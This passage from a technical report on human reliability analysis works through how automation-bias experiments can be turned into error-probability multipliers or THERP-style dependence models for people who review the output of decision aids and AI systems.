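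Each of these is a workaround, because nobody had AI in mind when setting the multipliers. A well-designed aid with a clear display would probably earn a neutral or favorable rating for ergonomics, although a clear display of a wrong answer may be what misleads the reviewer. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and PSFs for AI. They add that an analysis of an AI system that keeps learning could quickly become outdated, and that analysts can easily be too optimistic about how well people who rarely have to act will take over in an emergency.

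Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024), in *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, a paper from the PSAM 17 conference on probabilistic safety, argue that HRA methods consider trust within teams and organizations but neglect trust in automation. One method, Phoenix, has a factor for a team's confidence in its information, but this reflects trust in automation only indirectly. Cheng and colleagues want PSFs to include features of the automation itself, especially how much it does without human help and how well people can see what it is doing. These features affect trust and situational awareness, which in turn affect the chance of an error.

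Their distinction between two kinds of takeover would be useful in any such factor. In the first, the automation detects that it can't cope and alerts the operator. In the second, it fails without detecting the failure, so the operator has to discover the problem before taking over. Manzey's students coped much better when the aid was unavailable than when it was wrong, so a single multiplier for "automation failure" would probably be too high for the first kind and too low for the second.

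Trust is hard to use as a PSF. According to the studies that Cheng and colleagues review, making automation more transparent generally improves people's trust and awareness but can also produce too much trust. An analyst therefore can't assume that a more transparent aid deserves a lower multiplier. Cheng and colleagues give no multiplier, and they don't settle how to measure trust in a control room or how strongly it affects the probability of a failed takeover.

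Fernandes and colleagues raise another difficulty. When tasks shift between the operator and the automation as conditions change, the analyst may have to model many versions of the same accident, with the operator doing most of the work in some and only monitoring in others. Nobody yet knows how much the operator's awareness and workload differ between these versions.

Part of the obstacle is a lack of data. In describing its simulator research program, NRC names errors of commission and dependence as key gaps in HRA data. NRC uses "errors of commission" more broadly than automation bias research does, to cover any wrong action, such as checking the wrong alarm, whether or not an aid suggested it. Data on such errors would therefore help with automation bias only if the researchers also recorded what the aid recommended.

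## How is an experimental effect converted into a multiplier?

To get a multiplier from an experiment, an analyst divides the error rate of people who received wrong output from an aid by the error rate of people who handled the same cases without it. The result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. For example, Skitka's first study gives a ratio for omission errors of 13.6 or 2.2, depending on what counts as an error. If a reviewer's unaided error probability is 0.10, multiplying it by 2.2 gives a miss probability of 0.22, but multiplying it by 13.6 gives 1.36, which is impossible.

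The full procedure is:

1. Define the error and count the opportunities for it.
2. Choose the comparison group.
3. Extract the error rate in each group.
4. Compute the ratio and its confidence interval.
5. Take out the cases where the aid was right, if the published rates include them.
6. Apply the ratio to the baseline in the risk model.

### What counts as an error?

The opportunities for an omission error in this study were the six events that the aid failed to announce. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, and students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The risk ratio is therefore

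(2.44 / 6) / (0.18 / 6) = 0.407 / 0.030 = 13.6,

and the odds ratio is

(0.407 / 0.593) / (0.030 / 0.970) = 22.

Both figures depend on Skitka's lenient scoring of the unannounced events, in which any response counted as noticing. On the ordinary events, where only the correct response counted, students without the aid failed 18% of the time. Dividing 0.407 by 0.18 gives a multiplier of only about 2.2.

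The 2.2 isn't quite fair either, because it sets a lenient score for the aided students against a strict one for the others. We can estimate what a strict score would have given both groups. Suppose the unaided students were equally attentive on both kinds of event. Then they pressed nothing 3% of the time and the wrong button another 15%, which is about 16% of the events they noticed. If the aided students also pressed the wrong button on 16% of the events they noticed, they failed on

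0.407 + 0.593 × 0.16 = 0.50

of the unannounced events, and the ratio is 0.50 / 0.18, or about 2.7. The aid multiplied failures to notice by 13.6 but failures to respond correctly by only 2.7 or so.

The mix of events may explain part of the gap between 3% and 18%. The six unannounced events were two waypoints, two single gauges and two cases in which three gauges went red together. Single gauges made up well over half of the ordinary events. If one red gauge is easier to overlook than three, the ordinary events were harder on average, and the strict baseline for the six should be below 18%.

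An analyst should use the ratio based on the same definition of an error as the baseline in the risk model. For a miss probability, a reviewer who senses that something is off but makes the wrong correction has also failed, so the analyst should use the strict definition, which gives a ratio near 2.7. A method such as IDHEAS, which estimates detection separately from understanding and action, could use 13.6 for detection alone.

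The comparison group can matter just as much. The mammogram study in *Augmentation or erosion* compared wrong suggestions with right ones, which gives a ratio of 3.95 for inexperienced radiologists. Converting that to a multiplier requires the factor by which right suggestions cut errors, which can't be worked out from the study. Among Skitka's students, those with the aid failed on 5.6% of the ordinary events and those without it on 18.4%, a factor of 0.31. The radiologists' multiplier would be about 1.2 if right suggestions helped them as much, and 3.95 if right suggestions didn't help them at all.

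### How precise is the ratio?

Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, note that statisticians typically analyse ratios on a logarithmic scale. On that scale a halving and a doubling are equally large, which they are not on an ordinary one. If a of n₁ opportunities ended in an error with the aid, and c of n₀ without it, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is

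√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀).

Skitka's averages imply about 97.6 misses with the aid and 7.2 without it, each out of 240 opportunities, which is a ratio of 13.6. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is 0.375. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the log scale, which is equivalent to dividing and multiplying 13.6 by about 2.1, so it runs from 6.5 to 28. Nearly all of its width comes from the small number of misses, about seven, by unaided students.

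Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 240 opportunities as independent. They came from about 40 students, and a student who misses one event is more likely to miss the next. The second study, in which everyone had the aid, shows how strong this clustering is. If each person had independently missed each of the six events with a 31% chance, the standard deviation of misses per person would have been 1.13. It was 1.81, so the variance was about 2.6 times as large as independence would produce. With that much clustering, 240 observations carry about as much information as 94 independent ones.

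Widening the interval accordingly gives a range from about 4 to 44. This assumes that misses cluster as strongly among unaided students as among aided ones, which seven misses are too few to check. The results still clearly support the finding that the aid made students less watchful, but the upper end of the multiplier's range is eleven times the lower end.

An experiment that gives each person one chance to err avoids clustering but usually has very few errors to count. In the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 1 of 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. The risk ratio is 6.0, with an interval from 0.9 to 41, but one unaided student's answer could have changed this multiplier substantially. If one more unaided student had erred, it would have been 3.0. If none had erred, the ratio would have been undefined,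 and the common remedy of adding half an error and half a correct answer to each group would have given 12.9.

A better remedy is to use more data for the baseline. The unaided students in that simulation also got about 9% of the 18 ordinary faults wrong. Dividing 43% by 9% gives a ratio of 4.8, and one student's answer can no longer halve or double it. This assumes that the misdiagnosed fault was about as hard as the others.

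A study in which nobody errs in either group contributes nothing to an estimate of the risk ratio or odds ratio, according to the handbook of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The study can still be useful in HRA, because it is evidence that both error probabilities are low.

For rare events, the handbook recommends the Peto method, which estimates an odds ratio from the difference between the observed number of errors and the number expected if the aid made no difference. The method suits modest effects but is very inaccurate for large ones. For Skitka's omission errors, it gives an odds ratio of about 9 instead of 22.

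The commission errors in her study don't give a usable ratio, because the unaided students made essentially no errors on the events where the aid gave the others a wrong directive. Adding half an error to each group would produce a multiplier above 300, but that value would be an artifact of the correction. When people almost never make an error without the aid, the analyst should use the observed rate with the aid, here 65%, instead of a multiplier, as a direct estimate of the miss probability for a similar aid and task.

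### Removing the cases where the aid was right

Many studies report performance over all cases, combining those where the advice was right with those where it was wrong. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid made 11.3 errors on average and those without it made 16.3, a ratio of 0.69. An analyst who used this ratio as the multiplier for automation bias would lower the reviewer's miss probability by almost a third.

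The 0.69 averages 88 events on which the aid helped with 12 on which it failed. If the aid is wrong in a share q of cases, then

overall error rate = q × miss probability + (1 − q) × error rate when the aid is right.

Rearranging this removes the dilution:

miss probability = [overall error rate − (1 − q) × error rate when the aid is right] / q.

For the aided students, q was 0.12, the overall error rate was 0.113 and the error rate on ordinary events was 0.056. The formula gives a miss probability of 0.53. This matches the direct count, in which students averaged 2.44 omission errors and 3.92 commission errors on the 12 events. The same calculation produced the earlier estimate of 38% for the Qazi trial.

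The correction works only if the study gives the error rate for cases where the aid was right. Without it, an overall error rate of 11.3% is compatible with any miss probability from 0, if all the errors fell on those cases, to 0.94, if none did. Even a close estimate of the missing rate may not be accurate enough. When the aid is wrong in 12% of cases (q = 0.12), overestimating that rate by one percentage point lowers the calculated miss probability by more than seven points. If the aid were wrong in only 2% of cases, the same mistake would lower it by 49 points.

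Diluted ratios also don't carry over from one aid to another. Suppose the students' aid had failed on 2 events in 100 instead of 12, and everyone had behaved as before on each kind of event. The overall ratio would have dropped from 0.69 to about 0.37, although nobody had become better at catching the aid's errors.

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts cut the rate at which students prescribed dangerous medicines to 0.17 of the rate without alerts, and wrong alerts raised it to 1.6 times that rate. An analyst who averaged the six scenarios with alerts, three for each condition, would get a ratio of 0.88 and conclude that the software slightly reduced omission errors. This dilution would hide the increase caused by wrong alerts. A risk analyst needs the two ratios separately to weight them by how often the aid being assessed is right or wrong.

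### Moving the ratio to a new baseline

At the experiment's baseline, an unaided rate of 3%, the risk ratio of 13.6 and the odds ratio of 22 both give the 41% that the aided students missed. They give different results when applied to a different baseline. To apply an odds ratio, the analyst converts the baseline to odds, multiplies, and converts back to a probability. A baseline of 0.10 has odds of 0.111. Multiplying by 22 gives odds of 2.46, which is a probability of 2.46 / 3.46, or 0.71.

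| Evidence | Risk ratio | Resulting miss probability | Odds ratio | Resulting miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard's four pooled studies | 1.26 | 0.126 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Skitka, omissions against the 18% baseline | 2.2 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| The same, with the strict score estimated for both groups | 2.7 | 0.27 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Skitka, omissions against the 3% baseline | 13.6 | 1.36 | 22 | 0.71 |

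The odds ratio can't produce a probability above 1, but 0.71 may still be wrong. Applying a risk ratio to a new baseline assumes that wrong machine output multiplies the probability of error by the same factor at every baseline, and applying an odds ratio assumes this of the odds. An experiment at a single baseline can't test either assumption.

A third method is to use the risk ratio for catching an event instead of missing one. Cochrane warns in its training slides that risk ratios can differ greatly depending on whether the analyst counts the good outcome or the bad one. The aided students caught 59% of the unannounced events and the unaided students 97%, so the ratio for catching an event is 0.61. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors alone would then catch 0.90 × 0.61, or 55%, with the aid and miss 45%. From the same two rates, the three methods give miss probabilities of 1.36, 0.71 and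 0.45.

The experiment by Lyell and colleagues offers a rough test, because the same students had two very different baselines, 49.1% for omission errors and 7.4% for commission errors:

| Measure | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio for errors | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Odds ratio | 3.6 | 22 |
| Risk ratio for correct decisions | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The ratio for correct decisions barely changed, while the other two changed more than fivefold. This pattern would be expected if wrong output makes people skip a check they would otherwise have made. The next section examines that explanation as an alternative to the multiplier. One experiment with two kinds of error is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a good reason not to treat the odds ratio as the safe default merely because it keeps probabilities below 1.

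Analysts can avoid most of this trouble by choosing an experiment whose unaided error rate is close to their own baseline. If one baseline is several times the other, they should calculate the result in all three ways and use the resulting range in the risk model.

They must also make sure that the baseline and the other PSFs don't already contain part of the effect. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, show how large this double counting could be. In incident reports from Korean nuclear plants, mentions of stress and complexity have a correlation of 0.588. If the data behind SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 for high complexity came from situations that also tended to be stressful, part of the 5 is due to stress. In their model, the multiplier for complexity alone falls to 2.59, and the stress that usually accompanies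 high complexity contributes the remaining factor of 1.93 (2.59 × 1.93 = 5).

The size of that correction depends on strong assumptions. Takao and colleagues treat multipliers as normally distributed with equal spreads, although a normal distribution allows negative values, which a multiplier can't take. A randomised experiment mostly avoids double counting when measuring the effect, because chance decides who gets the aid and other conditions should be similar in both groups. Double counting can still occur when the analyst applies the result. If people under heavy workload make more errors partly because they rely on their aids, a workload multiplier based on such people already includes some automation bias.

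### SPAR-H's correction for probabilities above 1

SPAR-H has its own way of dealing with results like 1.36. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to replace the simple product with another formula when it exceeds 1. If p is the baseline HEP and k the product of all the multipliers, the corrected probability is

kp / [p(k − 1) + 1].

This looks like an arbitrary device for keeping the answer below 1, but it is exactly what results from multiplying the odds by k. The baseline odds are p / (1 − p), so the new odds are kp / (1 − p). To turn odds into a probability, we divide them by one plus themselves:

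[kp / (1 − p)] / [1 + kp / (1 − p)] = kp / (1 − p + kp) = kp / [p(k − 1) + 1].

The k in the corrected formula is therefore an odds ratio, and an analyst who enters a risk ratio will underestimate the effect. With p = 0.10, the formula gives 0.60 if k is the risk ratio of 13.6, instead of the 0.71 it gives with the odds ratio of 22. At the experiment's own baseline of 0.03, the odds ratio reproduces the observed 41%, while the risk ratio gives 30%.

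Applying the correction only when the product exceeds 1 can also make the HEP drop sharply as conditions get worse. With a baseline of 0.10 and a combined multiplier of 9.9, the HEP is 0.99. If conditions worsen slightly and the multiplier rises to 10.1, the product is 1.01, so the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.53. An analyst who uses the correction should apply it to every multiplier in the model, including those whose product with the baseline is below 1.

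Other methods handle calculated probabilities above 1 more crudely. According to Baweja and colleagues, the guidance for CREAM, a method from the 1990s, is to cap them at 1. A HEART developer told Baweja and colleagues that a probability above 1 usually indicates a serious problem with the task, and that finding the most influential factors matters more than precise numbers. That advice is reasonable for someone redesigning a task but less helpful to someone who needs a number for a risk model, because a cap treats products of 1.4 and 14 as the same certain failure.

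Baweja and colleagues tested IDHEAS by combining the three most severe weights for each function with a range of base probabilities. The HEP exceeded 1 in 2% of the cases for team coordination and 86% for understanding, and the largest value was 48. (These percentages correct the range of about 1% to nearly 50% given in the section on HRA methods, which was based on the size of the excessive HEPs instead of their share.) Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped transformation that keeps HEPs in the same order while holding them below 1. SPAR-H's formula also gives an S-shaped curve when the HEP is plotted against the logarithm of the multiplier.

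### Scores, response times and trust ratings

Some experiments report average scores instead of error rates. Statisticians often express the difference between two averages as a standardised mean difference, d, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. A common formula converts it to an odds ratio:

ln(odds ratio) = (π / √3) × d ≈ 1.81d.

The formula assumes that every answer has an underlying quality and counts as an error if that quality falls below a cutoff. It also assumes that quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, with the same spread in both groups. One standard deviation of this distribution corresponds to π / √3, or 1.81, units of log odds, so shifting the curve by d standard deviations changes the log odds of an error by 1.81d, wherever the cutoff lies. A d of 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 2.5, which would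 raise a baseline error probability of 0.10 to 0.22.

Skitka's data allow a check, because they include both the error rates and the standard deviations:

| Events | d | Odds ratio from the formula | Odds ratio from the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 unannounced events: more misses with the aid | 1.50 | 15 | 22 |
| 88 ordinary events: fewer errors with the aid | 1.16 | 8.1 | 3.8 |

The formula's estimate is too low for the first comparison and more than double the correct value for the second. Unequal spread probably explains much of the first discrepancy, since nearly all the unaided students had no misses and the aided students varied widely. The second discrepancy has a more general cause, which is that a total over 88 events averages out a student's luck on single events. This makes the standard deviation smaller relative to the difference in means than it would be for single responses,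 so d is larger. The resulting odds ratio is a better measure of whether a student's *total* falls below some mark than of whether the student errs on one event.

The same objection applies to composite diagnostic scores. Given the standard deviation, the formula would convert the 14-point gap in the Qazi trial into an odds ratio. But that ratio wouldn't describe the odds of any defined event, because the score has no cutoff that separates a harmless answer from one that injures a patient.

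Response times can yield an HEP only if there is a deadline. The gauges in the flight simulation returned to normal after ten seconds, so the share of responses that would take longer than ten seconds is an error probability. The average response time isn't enough to calculate that share, because two groups with the same average can have very different numbers of slow responses. Without a deadline, it isn't clear whether slower responses are worse. In the life-support simulation, students who noticed that the diagnosis was wrong spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed the error did not.

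Trust ratings are even less like an HEP, because no level of trust counts as an error. They may help explain why some reviewers err more than others, but people can follow a recommendation they distrust, as participants in the primary care vignettes often did.

### Pooling studies with different baselines

Most methods of meta-analysis calculate a weighted average, and more precise studies usually get more weight. With risk ratios, this favours studies in which people made many errors even without an aid. Hillson's physicians had a baseline error rate of 70%, which left their risk ratio of 1.24 little room to vary. It therefore looks very precise, with a standard error of about 0.10 on the logarithmic scale. The standard error for Skitka's omission errors is about 0.60 after allowing for clustering.

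Weighting the two studies by the inverse of the squared standard error gives Hillson's about 37 times as much weight as Skitka's and produces a pooled risk ratio of 1.3, almost exactly what Hillson found. At that ratio, Skitka's aided students would have missed 4% of the unannounced events, but they actually missed 41%. Giving the studies equal weight produces a ratio of about 4, which would put the error rate of Hillson's physicians at nearly 290%.

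Pooling odds ratios keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but the pooled value fits neither group well. The two studies' odds ratios are 2.9 and 22, and averaging them with equal weights on the logarithmic scale gives about 8. Applying that ratio to each group's baseline predicts an error rate of 95% for the physicians, whose actual rate was 87%, and 20% for the students, whose actual rate was 41%.

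Plotting each study's ratio against its baseline and reading off the value for the risk model's baseline can mislead, because the baseline is also the ratio's denominator. If a few unaided participants happen to do unusually well, the study gets a low baseline and a high ratio, so chance alone will create a downward slope. Most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate reliably why results vary, and the literature on automation bias has even fewer that share a task, a type of error and an unaided comparison.

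A random-effects meta-analysis is the more realistic choice here because it allows the true effect to differ between studies. Its usual output is an average effect with a confidence interval, which reflects only the uncertainty about that average. The effect in the particular workplace a risk analyst is assessing could lie well outside this interval. The analyst therefore needs a prediction interval, which also accounts for the variation between studies. With only three or four comparable studies, the prediction interval will usually be very wide.

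## Should automation bias be modelled as a multiplier or as dependence?

A dependence model fits the experiments better than a multiplier, especially where reviewers rarely err without the aid. A multiplier treats the aid's wrong output as a condition, like stress, that increases the reviewer's usual error rate. A dependence model treats it as a first failure that makes the reviewer more likely to fail too. The choice matters most when the reviewer's usual error rate is low, as is common in HRA. If a reviewer working alone errs once in 1,000 cases, the multiplier of 1.26 from the clinical meta-analysis gives a miss probability of 0.00126, while a dependence model fitted to Skitka's omission data gives about 0.39.

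### THERP's dependence levels

The standard dependence formulas come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. The formulas give the probability that someone fails at a task when the preceding task has failed. In them, N is the probability of failing at that task on its own.

| Dependence | Formula | Result for N = 0.03 | Result for N = 0.10 |
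|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Skitka's unaided students missed 3% of the unannounced events, while her aided students missed 41%, which falls between moderate and high dependence. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, which is above high dependence. Even "low" dependence has a large effect when N is small, raising an error probability from 0.001 to 0.051.

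THERP's formulas were meant for two human tasks, so applying them to an aid and its reviewer extends their use. The qualitative guidance still applies fairly well. Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, notes that a shift supervisor checking an operator in a new crew may have low dependence, while an operator checking the supervisor may have high dependence, because people avoid questioning their superiors. A reviewer could treat an aid like the operator or like the supervisor.

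The numbers are less well supported than the guidance. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for the numbers and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

### A check that sometimes does nothing

Yang and Park rewrite the five formulas as one weighted average of certain failure and baseline performance. With c as the weight on certain failure,

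miss probability = c + (1 − c) × N.

Setting c to 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2 gives low, moderate or high dependence. In the formula, the reviewer's check fails outright with probability c, perhaps because the reviewer skips it. Otherwise, the reviewer performs exactly as they would without the aid.

Rearranging gives c from an experiment's two error rates. For Skitka's omission errors,

c = (miss probability − N) / (1 − N) = (0.407 − 0.030) / 0.970 = 0.39.

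A reviewer with an unaided error probability of 0.10 then has a miss probability of 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.10 = 0.45, and lets through 90 of the aid's 200 errors instead of 20. The ratio for catching an event gave the same 45% in the previous section because that ratio equals 1 − c.

The scoring problem that lowered the risk ratio from 13.6 to about 2.7 doesn't change c, which is still 0.39 with the strict scores estimated for both groups, 0.50 and 0.18. Those estimates assume that both groups pressed the wrong button equally often once they had noticed an event. c stays the same because of that assumption, so the result isn't independent support for the model. It is still convenient, because an analyst can change the definition of an error without re-estimating the aid's influence.

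A second reviewer is also less effective under the model. If two reviewers each have a miss probability of 0.45 and don't influence each other, 41 of the 200 errors get past both, compared with 2 if each missed 10%. Even 41 may be too low, since Skitka's two-person crews made about as many errors as students working alone.

Yang and Park apply the same calculation to students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimate values of c from 0.20 to 1. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. They set N at 0.001, SPAR-H's baseline for actions, although the students failed far more often. For example, one step went wrong in a third of trials, and using that rate as N would lower one of the estimates from 0.53 to 0.30. The true N is probably between these two values, because the observed failures already include some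 dependence.

### Testing the two models

A good model should let an analyst use a number from one experiment to predict the result of another. The table below shows the error rates predicted from Skitka's omission data for Manzey's students in the life-support simulation, Lyell's medical students, Jabbour's clinicians and Hillson's physicians.

| Task and wrong output | Unaided error rate | Predicted with c = 0.39 | Predicted with an odds ratio of 22 | Observed |
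|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life support, wrong diagnosis | 7% | 43% | 63% | 43% |
| Prescribing, false alert | 7% | 44% | 64% | 64% |
| Hospital diagnosis, biased AI | 27% | 55% | 89% | 38% |
| Prescribing, missing alert | 49% | 69% | 96% | 78% |
| ECGs, wrong report | 70% | 82% | 98% | 87% |

The dependence model is closer in four of the five rows. The risk ratio of 13.6 does worse than either the odds ratio or the dependence model, predicting 97% for the life-support simulation and more than 100% for everything else. The dependence model is also closer when Hillson's physicians are used to predict how Skitka's aided students would perform, though neither prediction is accurate. The students missed 41% of the unannounced events, whereas the physicians' odds ratio of 2.9 predicts 8% and their c of 0.57 predicts nearly 60%.

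No single c fits every experiment, which is unsurprising given how much the aids and tasks differ. The values in this table range from about 0.15 for the clinicians with biased AI to 0.61 for the medical students with false alerts. An analyst still has to choose an experiment that resembles the workplace, but a mismatch in the baseline distorts the estimate less.

The clearest evidence against a multiplier comes from tasks that people almost never get wrong alone. In Skitka's study, the baseline for commission errors was practically zero, and no multiplier can raise zero to the observed 65%. The dependence model can, because its miss probability equals c when the baseline N is zero. Nobody has tested whether c stays as high in a control room, where a low baseline may reflect years of practice and strict procedures rather than an easy task.

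A single c also leaves out differences between people. The breakdown of commission errors in Skitka's first study implies that students who had followed one wrong directive followed each of the others 73% of the time, compared with 51% for students who had rejected one. If a risk model includes several errors that the same reviewer must catch, it should let c vary between reviewers instead of drawing each miss independently.

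### Do people really skip the check?

Bahner's studies support the idea of a skipped check, because most participants who followed a wrong diagnosis hadn't verified it properly. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues fits that idea less well, since 11 of the 18 students who made the error had opened every reading they needed.

In their second experiment, 88 engineering students used the version of the aid that also carried out repairs. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown.

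Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly, and three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

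Ten of the 11 therefore fit a model in which the check has no effect, as long as c covers checks that people carry out without taking anything in. Some of the four may have noticed the contradiction and misremembered it, much as Mosier's pilots "remembered" signs of fire that had not been there. The eleventh student fits an odds multiplier better, because someone who considers all the evidence and counts the aid's advice as one more piece of it multiplies the odds, as in Bayes' rule.

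An analyst therefore can't take c directly from a log of skipped checks. In the first experiment, 7 of the 42 aided students (17%) erred after an incomplete check, but the error rates imply a c of 0.38.

### Cases that are hard for both

The reviewer and the aid may also fail together because the case itself is difficult. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures for software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. All the cases in their example are cancers, so a failure is a missed cancer.

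| Cases | Share of cases | Aid fails | Reader fails when the aid fails | Reader fails when the aid succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Across easy and difficult cases together, the reader fails on 46% of the cancers that the aid misses and 16% of those it marks. Part of this gap is due to difficulty rather than the aid's influence, because difficult cases make up 10% of all cancers but 39% of those the aid misses. If the aid had no influence, and the reader failed on 14% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones whether or not the aid marked them, the reader would still fail on 24% of the cancers that the aid misses. Shared difficulty therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the gap.

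The general formula for two failures that don't influence each other on any given case is

P(both fail) = P(aid fails) × P(reader fails) + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the aid are also hard for the reader. In the version without influence, the aid fails on 10.4% of cancers and the reader on 16.6%. If these failures were independent, both would fail on 1.7% of cancers. They actually both fail on 2.5%, and the covariance is the difference. It can also be negative, if the aid is especially good at the cancers people overlook. Such an aid could be valuable even if it did worse than other aids on the rest.

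Strigini and colleagues point out that dividing cases into easy and difficult doesn't fully solve the problem. The difficult cases will still vary in difficulty, and the aid and the reader may both fail on the hardest of them.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, avoided this problem by comparing readers with and without CAD software on the same cases. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers had chosen these so that the software failed on 20 of them. When the readers missed surprisingly many cancers, the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software.

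| Software's output | Cancers missed without it | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked correctly | 10% | 19% |
| Marks only in the wrong places | 34% | 47% |
| No marks at all | 54% | 79% |

The readers who never saw the software's output missed 54% of the cancers it had left unmarked and 10% of those it had marked correctly, so difficulty alone produced a fivefold difference. With the software, readers missed 79% of the unmarked cancers. The software's effect is the rise from 54% to 79%, a risk ratio of about 1.5. An analyst who compared 79% with 10% would get a ratio of about 8 and wrongly attribute all of it to automation bias.

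Six experienced readers later examined the cancers knowing where they were, and from their comments the researchers judged that six cancers were probably undetectable. Excluding those six, the original readers missed 46% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 67% with it. This gives a c of 0.39, the same as for Skitka's students. The match is partly luck, because the researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the software also missed more of the correctly marked cancers. If that reflects a general difference between the groups, correcting for it lowers c to about 0.32.

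For cancers where the software had marked only the wrong places, c was about 0.18. Readers may have taken a mammogram without any marks as a sign that nothing was there. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching early, while others saw something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. A skipped check describes the readers who stopped early well, but the others were weighing the absence of a mark as evidence.

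In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a larger data set, from a trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the software. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. They found that the software raised the share of easier cancers caught by the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal cases by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the share of difficult cancers caught by the six best readers by 14.5 points.

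A dependence model would predict something like this. If the reader's check fails outright, the failure does the most harm when the reader would otherwise have caught the cancer. Good readers therefore have the most to lose, particularly since the software failed mainly on difficult cancers. With a multiplier, weaker readers would usually lose more, because they have more errors to multiply. But the evidence is weak, since the researchers set the group boundaries after seeing the results, and the best group had only six readers.

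### Counting the same cause twice

Shared difficulty leads to double counting when an analyst combines automation bias with a PSF for complexity. Suppose a reviewer working alone errs on 10% of cases overall but on 25% of those the aid gets wrong. With a c of 0.39, the miss probability is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.25 = 0.54. An analyst who compares this with the overall 10% gets a multiplier of 5.4. If the analyst also raises the baseline to 0.25 because the cases are complex, the result is 5.4 × 0.25, or about 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. In the dependence model, comparing 0.54 with the overall 10% gives a c of 0.49, and raising the baseline to 0.25 then gives a miss probability of 0.62, which is too high but still below 1.

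The effect of training depends on where its PSF is applied in the calculation. Suppose extensive experience halves the baseline from 0.10 to 0.05. The miss probability is then 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.05 = 0.42. Halving the final 0.45 instead would give 0.225, which assumes that experience reduces the aid's influence as much as it reduces people's own mistakes. SPAR-H avoids this assumption by applying its PSFs first and THERP's formulas afterwards, as Hamza explains.

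Some training and experience may lower c itself, but the analyst needs separate evidence for that. Skitka's training on automation bias, for example, reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An analyst who takes c from the trained group shouldn't give further credit for the same training.

When modelling the interface, the analyst risks counting a single event twice. If c already represents the effect of a wrong recommendation on the screen, a PSF for misleading instruments should not cover that recommendation again. It can still cover a separate defect, such as a gauge that is hard to read. In general, conditions that would make the task harder without the aid belong in N, and the influence of the aid's output belongs in c.

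### Data that would tell the models apart

The most useful experiment would test people on cases they almost never get wrong alone. Suppose three models all agree that a wrong aid raises a 10% error rate to 45%. For cases with an unaided error rate of 1%, they predict very different results:

| Model | Predicted miss probability | Expected errors in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of 4.5 | 4.5% | 2 |
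| Odds ratio of 7.4 | 7% | 3 or 4 |
| Dependence with c = 0.39 | 40% | 20 |

Even a small experiment could distinguish 20 errors from three. It would need several hundred unaided trials to establish that the baseline is about 1%, but only a modest number of trials in which the aid is wrong. Including harder cases would show whether the miss probability rises linearly with the unaided error rate, as the dependence model implies.

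For each case, the experimenters should randomly assign participants to see right or wrong output, so that the difficulty of the case isn't mistaken for the influence of the output. They should also give each person several wrong outputs, to measure how much c varies, and ask some participants immediately afterwards what the evidence showed.

Planted errors can't show how often a real aid fails on the cases that people also find hard. To measure this, an organisation could have reviewers judge a sample of its cases without the aid, then compare their error rates on the cases the aid got wrong and on the rest.

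## How should the multiplier change with the aid's apparent reliability?

The more reliable an aid seems, the larger its multiplier should be, because people check less when they expect the aid to be right. Experiments support that direction, but they have tested only a few levels of reliability, and hardly any at 99% or above. A larger multiplier doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since a more reliable aid also makes fewer errors, but it is dangerous when the aid only seems to have improved.

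### Actual, stated and perceived reliability

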